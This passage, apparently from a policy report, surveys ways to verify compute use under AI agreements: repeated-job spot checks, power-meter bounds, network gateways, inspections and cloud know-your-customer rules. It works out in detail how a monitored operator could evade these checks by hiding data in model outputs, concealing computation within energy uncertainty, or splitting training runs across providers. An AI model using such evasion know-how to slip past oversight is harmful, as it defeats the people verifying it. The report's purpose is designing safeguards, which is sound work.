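The number of checks does not depend on the site's size. This site supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so repeating 60 segments of one chip-hour each would use almost none of its daily chip time. Even 3,000 checks would use little more than 0.1%.

The timing of the checks matters more. A 58-day run on 5% of the chips is only about 0.8% of the site's work over a year. Sixty checks spread over the whole year would have only a 38% chance of including any of that run, so the verifier should draw a new sample every month.

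The formula also assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If repetition worked only half the time, 60 checks would have a 78% chance of catching an operator when 5% of segments were false. Faults can also cause mismatches in honest segments. If they affected 1% of segments, 60 checks would have a 45% chance of producing at least one mismatch even if the operator were honest. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for common faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

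Cankaya argues that random checks can deter an operator that needs to stay undetected, because failing a single check exposes it. An operator should decide against cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. The argument is less convincing if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

### Why two honest runs can differ

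Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

AI accelerators add millions of numbers, in an order that can depend on the software and on how many requests they are processing together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. This usually affects only the last digits of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Models also choose tokens partly at random, but the operator can record the random-number generator's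 starting value, or seed, so that the verifier can repeat the choices.

A verifier can allow for small differences, but an operator can use that tolerance to hide information in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, using shared seeds. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues used those results in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) to calculate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, compared with up to about 17 bits per token without verification.

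Removing the differences altogether would be better. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2025 work by the company Thinking Machines Lab showing that many inference programs already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for its V4 model that gives the same results however many requests the chips process together, reportedly with little slowdown. Exact checking therefore looks increasingly practical for inference, if the operator logs all these settings and the verifier has identical hardware or can simulate it.

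A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Such proofs could in principle make it unnecessary to repeat a job, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge them impractical at scale because they take an enormous amount of computation.

Even a perfect match confirms only that a particular model produced a particular answer. Harack and colleagues point out that defensive and criminal hacking may look the same to someone who does not know the context. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is an approved model working on a prohibited task.

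### Adding up chip-hours

The verifier can start looking for work missing from the list by accounting for chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. Suppose repeated samples suggest that the declared jobs needed 200,000, and maintenance records explain another 12,000. The remaining 28,000 chip-hours equal about 1,170 chips working all day. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight months.

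The remainder may be idle time, which is common at commercial sites. The verifier would need evidence that the chips were idle, such as results from the memory test that Monfared and colleagues designed.

An operator could also exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. If it ran them 10% faster than it claimed, it would gain 20,000 chip-hours a day at this site without leaving a gap in the accounts. The verifier can repeat a job on identical chips and compare the time with the operator's claim, but the operator may have faster software it has not disclosed. This is another reason the verifier needs to know the highest utilisation the operator could achieve.

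### What a power meter cannot rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might try to calculate how much energy the declared work should have used and compare it with the reading on a sealed meter.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation would escape this comparison. Unlike their work on recognising training from its power cycle, this study asks how much computation took place, whatever its type. Their answer is a ratio, β:

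β = the most hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out ÷ the computation the machine could do at peak speed in the same period.

The ratio's denominator uses the number format of the declared work. If β is 0.5, the operator could hide work equal to half the machine's capacity without the total energy looking too high.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and the operator cannot tamper with it. They also assume that the declared work took place in the declared format, which the verifier has to confirm in some other way. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the chip's clock speed, its idle state and the format of any hidden work.

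A meter alone leaves so much room for hidden computation because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because fewer transistors switch. The chip's overhead, the power it draws before doing any work, ranged from about 60 to 101 watts after an allowance for measurement error. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

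The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, which for an A100 is 131 trillion of the 312 trillion 16-bit operations it can do per second.

1. The most power that honest work could draw is 131 × 2.19 + 101 = 388 watts.
2. The least power that the same work could draw is 131 × 1.10 + 60 = 204 watts.
3. The operator can therefore spend 184 watts on hidden work without exceeding what an honest operator might use.
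4. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 watts pays for 361 trillion hidden operations per second.
5. β is 361 ÷ 312 = 1.16.

The ratio can exceed 1 because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The declared work leaves 58% of the chip's time free, which is enough for hidden 8-bit work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. More declared work would leave too little chip time for this much hidden work, while less would give the operator less uncertainty about energy to exploit.

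The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, since it assumes the operator can minimise the energy used by everything at once. To find a lower bound, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy. One run did only the declared work, on data that made each operation use more energy. The other did the same number of declared operations on data that required less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations. The largest amount of hidden work was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

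If the lower figure also applied to 10,000 H100s, the operator could hide about 4.1 × 10^18 operations per second, slightly more than the same cluster would perform in ordinary training at 40% utilisation. But the hidden operations in the experiment were 8-bit integer arithmetic, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider a viable way to pre-train an advanced model. The operations behind the 1.16 figure multiplied zeros and produced nothing useful.

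Other evidence lowers the upper bound. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as part of a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed warm, with data in its memory | 0.059 |

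The bound drops to 0.34 only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, because changing the speed changes the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. No reliable method for determining the clock speed is ready to use, and without one the bound stays at about 1. The 0.071 figure comes from two tests using one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, and other useful work might take less energy.

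Even at 0.059, an operator could hide 10^25 operations in about 200 days at a site with 10,000 H100s. All the measurements were on individual A100s and used the chips' own energy counters. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would loosen the bounds. Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out a bound for a whole data centre, so for now energy accounting is better as a cross-check on chip-hours than as a replacement for them.

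### Tapping the network

An operator who secretly trains a model usually needs to get it out of the building or send its answers to someone outside. Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would monitor all the cables carrying data between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in five steps:

1. **Splitting the signal:** Passive splitters made of glass fibre divide the light in a cable, so both sides can observe what enters and leaves parts of the device. The splitters contain no electronics that either side would have to trust.
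2. **Cleaning the traffic:** The device overwrites technical fields in which an operator could hide a message. It uses random numbers that combine one secret choice from each side, so neither can control them. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, because the timing could carry a message too.
3. **Hashing:** The device hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out.
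4. **Later challenge:** The verifier chooses some of the stored hashes, and the operator has to produce the original traffic.
5. **Examination:** A protected facility repeats the work that supposedly produced the traffic and compares the result with the hash.

The operator has to store the traffic for as long as the verifier may ask for it. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate an upper limit of 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes that every token leaves in its own 200-byte message, so larger messages and ordinary data compression would make storage much cheaper.

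Hashes can reveal secrets if they cover too little data. A language model's vocabulary may contain about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could calculate the hash of every possible one-token message and use the matching hash to identify the original message. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. At 0.1 bits per token, a site with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer and that all the chips are serving at full speed. An operator who hid messages in fake hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day. Making inference exactly repeatable would therefore do more to stop leaks than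 further work on the gateway.

Taps at the edge of a data centre limit what can leave but do not prevent hidden work inside. They are least useful when the result of that work is very short, such as a yes or no, and they do not limit what the operator can send in. Cankaya and colleagues are also studying taps on the connections between chips, which would capture the computation more directly.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified the complete gateway but not built it. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Splitters and fast hashing hardware are already on the market, and the German stock exchange uses similar network taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their specification does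 not cover the examination facility or the physical security needed to ensure that no data bypasses the gateway.

### Where to examine the records

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues propose examining the records in a separate data centre that both sides would build and guard together in neutral territory. Narrow-purpose hardware at the operator's own site would do little more than record and hash network traffic, so both sides could inspect it more easily than an AI accelerator.

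The operator would send encrypted records to the neutral data centre, and the verifier would send its tests. Computers there would confirm that the records matched the earlier hashes, run the tests, give both sides the result and then delete the records. The operator would not see the verifier's test questions, and the verifier would not see the operator's model or customer data.

If the automatic tests were inconclusive, human assessors might examine some of the records and report only whether the records showed compliance. The assessors would still remember what they had seen, so Harack and colleagues consider restricting their later employment, or even isolating them for years, though they think isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

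Cankaya would instead put the examination facility inside the operator's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Each side would bring its own computer to repeat the job, and the facility would release a result only if the two computers' outputs matched. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit by deliberately producing a different output, so the two sides would have to set a limit on the number of faults.

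Both designs are still proposals. The neutral site gives the verifier more control over the building, while Cankaya's arrangement spares the operator from sending its secrets abroad. Military operators would probably prefer to keep their records in their own country.

### Evidence from the chip itself

The chips could also produce the evidence themselves. Nvidia's H100 and later chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data secret from whoever runs the hardware and lets the chip sign a statement about the software it is running. Chipmakers could add mechanisms designed for verification.

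| | Confidential computing on existing chips | New mechanisms on future chips | Separate hardware outside the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Both sides must trust the chipmaker and the secrecy of the chip's keys | Both sides must trust a new design that they cannot fully inspect | Both sides can inspect simple devices or make them together |
| **Cost** | No new chips, but some slowdown | Unknown, and requires chipmakers to take part | Unknown. Cankaya's target is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
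| **Secrecy** | Good unless someone breaks the chip's protection | Depends on the design | The verifier receives only hashes, but the operator must store detailed records |
| **Time to deploy** | Available now on recent chips | Several years | Perhaps several months for the devices, and a few years for a complete system |

The strongest argument for separate hardware is that rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering its visible layout. Confidential computing on the H100 was also not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, a serious weakness when the operator owns the building.

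A domestic regulator that trusts the chipmaker may find existing chips good enough and can start using them sooner. Separate hardware could cover older accelerators that lack confidential computing. Harack and colleagues suggest using both where possible, because an operator would then have to defeat two systems that depend on different components.

### What inspectors check

All these methods assume that the verifier knows about every chip and cable in the building. Inspectors first compare each accelerator's serial number with the declared list and the sales records. The Super Micro case showed that reading labels is not enough, so inspectors should also switch on a random selection of servers and check each chip's identity cryptographically.

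The inspectors then trace the cables to make sure none bypasses the network taps. They also check that the connections between groups of chips match the declared design. An extra cable could defeat a bandwidth limit even if every chip was on the list.

To find unlisted rooms, inspectors can compare the building with its plans and follow the power lines and coolant pipes. If a site has a 20-megawatt supply but the declared halls and their cooling account for only 14, the remaining 6 megawatts could power roughly 4,000 H100s, including their servers and cooling. The operator may be saving the capacity for an expansion, in which case inspectors should find an empty hall or unused electrical equipment.

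Cameras help show whether anyone moves equipment between visits. Harack and colleagues also suggest infrared cameras, microphones and vibration sensors, which could detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters, which machines they touch, the cabling of the taps and the outside of the building. Sensors would also monitor for unusual radio or sound signals and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of the optical parts and tamper-evident seals.

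The first inspection would take the most work. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return at random, when the verifier challenges something, and when the operator changes its equipment. Equipment changes could be frequent. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on one of Meta's training runs. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day, although not all would require a new part.

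An inspector could live near the site, or the operator could save repairs for a monthly visit. Waiting a month would leave up to 1.4% of the chips out of use if each failure disabled one chip, or about 11% if each failure disabled an eight-chip server. For a large site, a resident inspector would almost certainly cost less than losing 11% of its capacity.

Military operators may refuse visits to keep a site's location secret. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a shipping container, which both sides would inspect at a shared facility before the operator moved it to an undisclosed place. Sensors inside would keep reporting whether anyone had tampered with it. The idea is speculative, partly because the exact timing of a sound or electromagnetic pulse in the sensor data could reveal where the container was. The operator would also have to bring the container back for repairs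 or leave broken chips inside.

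## Identifying who is using rented compute and model APIs

An operator can accurately report every job in its data centre without knowing who the jobs were for. To find a hidden user, a verifier relies on cloud providers and API companies, which have customer information that satellites and power meters cannot provide.

### What a provider can see without reading content

Cloud providers already collect usage data for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these data are probably enough to estimate how much computation a customer has used and to recognise large-scale training. They would not show what data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran. Checking those would require access to the customer's code and data.

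| Information | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and company registration | Who signed the contract | The company may be a front |
| Ownership records | Who controls the customer | The listed owner may be acting for someone else |
| Payment details | Who pays, and which accounts share a payer | A reseller may pay for many unrelated customers |
| IP addresses, device identifiers and language settings | Where the user seems to be | Companies often route staff through another country |
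| Chips rented and hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | The purpose is unknown |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips work together, and how much data enters and leaves | Scientific simulations also need fast links |
| API requests | Volume, timing and similarities between accounts | Ordinary businesses automate their requests too |

Chip-hours are the hardest of these to falsify, because the provider measures them itself. Even if a customer gives a false name, the provider can calculate that 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

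Renting out chips also gives a provider more control than selling them. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a chip's seller has little control over who uses it after the first sale, while a cloud provider can keep checking the user and cut off access at any time.

### Checks from sign-up to review

Know-your-customer checks, which cloud companies would borrow from banking, work best in stages:

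1. **Opening an account.** The provider confirms the customer's identity and payment details and compares the name with sanctions lists. Most customers need nothing more.
2. **Placing a large order.** The customer has to say how many chips it wants and for how long, so that the provider can reserve them. The provider can then also ask who ultimately owns the customer and what the chips are for.
3. **Using the chips.** The provider adds up the chip-hours on all the accounts it believes belong to the same customer and compares the total with the order.
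4. **Reviewing unusual use.** Suppose a customer said it would run a chatbot, but its chips exchange data constantly and receive almost no outside requests. The provider asks for an explanation, and may ask for evidence.
5. **Restricting or reporting.** If the answers are poor, the provider can suspend the service or tell the authorities, where the law allows it.

Heim and Egan would require the full checks only above a compute threshold, initially 10^26 FLOP. Below that threshold, providers would tell the government every six months how much compute they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in small orders from one country might mean developers there were splitting up large jobs, or renting capacity for minor work to free their own chips for training.

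Shell companies are the obvious weakness. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an earlier paper by Egan and Heim, suggests that a government team could investigate large customers itself and make spot checks, since few organisations want that much compute. This seems realistic for customers at 10^26 FLOP, but much less so for the thousands of businesses that rent a few hundred chips.

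### One training run at ten providers

Suppose a developer splits a training run of 10^26 FLOP equally among ten providers. Each provider sees 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Heim and Egan's proposed threshold. If the ten parts run simultaneously for 100 days, each needs about 2,900 H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each provider earns about $14 million from what looks like a good mid-sized customer.

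The developer could also run the parts one after another, moving the partly trained model from provider to provider. With 29,000 chips at each provider, each part would take ten days. In either case, no provider would see the whole run, even if it had verified the customer's identity and read its annual report.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect such splitting if they pooled a modest amount of information. Their method works as follows:

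1. Each provider compares a job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The provider also counts any job that the customer declares as training.
2. Providers report the large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names.
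3. For each customer, the central body adds up the jobs that ran one after another.
4. It separately adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. It combines the two groups and flags the customer for inspection if the total computation or speed is too high.

Seferis and Fist suggest a first-step threshold of 10^24 for a legal threshold of 10^26. Each part of the example is ten times larger than the first-step threshold, so all ten providers would report their parts, and the central body would find that they add up to 10^26.

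The speed threshold is meant to ensure that a run slow enough to escape notice would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each part of the example exceeds this on its own. But a run split into ten parts, each just below the threshold, would still finish in about 110 days, so this threshold also works only if providers pool their reports.

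### Where the method could fail

Seferis and Fist argue that the method works even if customers disguise training, because a customer can add fake activity to a training job but cannot reduce the computation it needs. Rahman and Tajdari are less confident, warning that the defence fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each provider's classifier. Seferis and Fist's version is less vulnerable than most because it flags any sufficiently large job, but an inspector must then work out which of those jobs are training.

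Many innocent customers could exceed the compute threshold. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and plenty of companies that serve chatbots use more than that. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections on the grounds that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. That would limit the number of guilty customers, but not the number of innocent ones above the threshold.

Parallel jobs are harder to link than sequential ones because the method depends on detecting the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to remain easy to spot even if developers reduce it a thousandfold, and they treat a training job that sends data outside as suspicious in itself. The experiments they cite used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B and DiLoCoX have since shown that much larger models can be trained over slow connections.

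A rough calculation suggests that the data threshold would have to be very low. By the usual rule of thumb, a run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model of about 910 billion parameters. With the compression that Covenant-72B used, each part of the run would send about 25 gigabytes per exchange. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. At that rate, each part would send about 95 terabytes in 100 days.

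Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a million updates, a thousandfold reduction gives about 3,700 terabytes, so the compressed run would go undetected. A threshold 100 times lower would catch it, but also more customers who are only keeping backups with a second provider. Nobody has shown that this much compression works for a model of 910 billion parameters. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently, for example as specialised sub-models that the developer combined at the end.

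They also assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. That may be true of a whole training run, but many smaller cloud companies could probably supply 2,900 chips. A reporting system limited to the largest providers would miss these companies.

### Sharing information without sharing customer lists

The pooling works only if providers can tell when they are serving the same customer. Seferis and Fist's algorithm analyses one customer at a time, so ten shell companies with one owner would look like ten unrelated customers until an ownership check connected them.

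Exchanging customer lists could breach antitrust law because providers are competitors. Heim and Egan suggest that providers report only to the government, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. If one provider lists 40 customers near the threshold, another lists 60, and two customers are on both lists, each provider would learn only which two they share. The lists would have to identify customers by their ultimate owners, because two shell companies with the same owner but different names would not match otherwise.

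Payments offer another way to connect the accounts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, under the limits of one proposed treaty, would cost about $441 million. That estimate is for hardware the developer owns, but renting also creates payment records. In the example, somebody has to pay ten bills of $14 million each, and financial investigators already know how to look for large payments that someone has split into smaller ones.

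### American rules on remote access

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump rescinded the order a year later.

Congress has concentrated on export controls instead. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that American law controlled shipments of advanced chips but generally not the sale of computing time on them. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licences for remote access and impose penalties. The bureau would decide which chips, countries and customers to cover.

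The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a Senate version the previous month. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for the annual defence bill, and this bill was not among them.

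The bureau's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

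"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 with a 16-bit speed of 10^15 FLOP/s scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers far more than frontier training.

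The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Dividing a training run among unrelated providers might or might not make their data centres linked. If it does not, ten data centres just below the limit would together hold 7,500 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 39 days.

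The rule's paperwork requirements are its most useful part for detection. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to companies in the restricted countries and keep records of the data centre's own checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if the data centre will not provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers intermediaries, and it applies when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

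This is effectively a narrow duty to identify customers. A data centre that asks only about links to restricted countries could still rent chips to a front company whose owner is based in India or Switzerland and has no apparent ties to a restricted country.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export regulations, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks the bureau's current claim that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Data centres that already provide computing above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

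Nvidia told buyers that it would stop selling to companies that rent more than half of their accelerators to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Under Nvidia's policy, a cloud company with 10,000 H100s could rent 5,000 to Chinese customers, but it would need a government licence to rent them more than 750. NDTV Profit also reports that the American government has alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. Even if that is true, it is unclear whether renting them was illegal at the time.

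Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that suspected it was hosting part of a split run could then report it to the department, but would not be required to.

### Distillation through an API

A customer can gain capability from an API without renting any chips. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A customer becomes a hidden user if it conceals its identity to get around terms that forbid distillation.

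In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | Anthropic's stated basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
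| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Metadata, technical infrastructure and the timing of the company's product plans |

The average account made only about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might make, but the accounts stood out when Anthropic compared them. Those it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the MiniMax accounts' traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

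Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with all three companies. Metadata that points to named employees is good evidence of who used an account, but weaker evidence that their employer ordered the activity or trained a model on the answers. Thirteen million exchanges are hard to explain as employees acting out of curiosity. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek might have been for testing, although that would leave the coordination between accounts unexplained. None of the three companies responded when reporters first asked for comment.

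OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to the House committee on China. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the models' answers. The memo gave no comparable count of accounts or exchanges. DeepSeek's researchers had denied an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling *Nature*'s reviewers that their R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. A model can therefore resemble a competitor's without deliberate distillation, so the API company's logs are better evidence of distillation than the resemblance is.

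Compute thresholds would not detect distillation on this scale. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, about as many as Covenant-72B's developers used to turn it into a chat model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. The API company would not notice the load either. At the serving speeds estimated earlier, about 50 H100s could generate all the answers in 100 days, even with a 700-billion-parameter model.

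The answers a customer gets from a model API cannot replace a whole training programme, because the customer still needs a capable model to start from. But an estimate of a developer's capability based only on its chips will miss what the developer's models have learned from someone else's model.

### When the customer is an army

Armed forces usually buy cloud services under their own names, so the provider knows who the customer is but may not know what the services are used for. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The report described mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, a use that Microsoft's terms of service prohibit.

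Microsoft opened a review and brought in an outside law firm. It examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and said it did not look at the customer's content. In September it announced that the records supported parts of the Guardian's report, and cited the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It then disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

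Microsoft had said in May, after an earlier review, that it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI products had been used to harm people in Gaza. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, since surveillance and targeting are different allegations. But Microsoft held the relevant billing records before August and acted only after journalists with inside sources told it what to look for. From those records, Microsoft could confirm that the unit was using a lot of storage, but not that the stored files were phone calls.

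Even a military customer with strict rules about who may handle its data can fail to notice who is working on its systems. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, with Americans known as "digital escorts" supervising them. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement until ProPublica exposed it. Congress has since banned it. The case did not involve a hidden user.

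### Privacy, cost and discrimination

Each of the main objections to customer checks has a proposed safeguard, but the safeguards tend to weaken detection.

| Objection | Proposed safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Providers would spy on their customers | Record identity and usage totals, but not code or data | The purpose of the work stays unknown |
| A shared database would expose trade secrets | Replace names with identifiers | Someone must be able to link them to real owners |
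| Checks cost too much | Apply them only above a high threshold | Split orders fall below it |
| Country-wide bans punish innocent companies | Restrict only listed organisations | A listed organisation can use a front company |
| Customers will move to providers abroad | Agree on common rules between countries | Some countries may refuse |

The privacy objection is weakest for chip-hours, which providers already record for billing, and stronger for APIs, where the company can read the requests. Comparing payment methods and timing across accounts is less intrusive than reading every conversation, and Anthropic says those comparisons exposed one of the campaigns. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove facts about their jobs without revealing the rest. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into chips and servers would take two to four years.

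Heim and Egan opposed a country-wide ban in 2023, partly because it would push customers towards Chinese chips or less regulated providers. They preferred to block organisations on the American government's list of restricted entities. The November 2026 rule goes much further, because it requires a licence based on where a company or its parent is headquartered. A Lebanese or Iraqi company needs the same licence as a Chinese one, although few Lebanese or Iraqi companies are likely to want 750 H100s.

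Smaller customers may still be affected. A provider could lose its supply of chips if it wrongly accepts a customer but loses only one sale if it wrongly refuses one, so it has good reason to turn away any business whose ownership is foreign or hard to document. Requiring providers to give reasons and allow appeals would make these refusals fairer, but it would also show a real front company which of its documents had failed.

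## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to act

A verifier trying to determine whether a site is secretly training a model usually has several weak pieces of evidence rather than one conclusive piece. Their combined strength depends on whether a single mistake or innocent cause could explain them all.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself, covering declared work, undeclared work at known sites, and hidden sites.

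| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | An operator may break the chips' security |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power readings and repeated jobs show whether the declared work explains all the computing | Imprecise, and may need millions of devices |
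| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations deliberately | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Staff give away violations by accident | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and break into networks | Other countries can't easily check the results |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the three technical layers until there has been much more research and testing.

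An operator can choose which kind of violation to commit and will probably choose the one the verifier is worst at detecting, so six layers do not guarantee six chances to catch a cheater. If every layer works well for checking known sites but poorly for finding hidden ones, the operator will build a hidden site.

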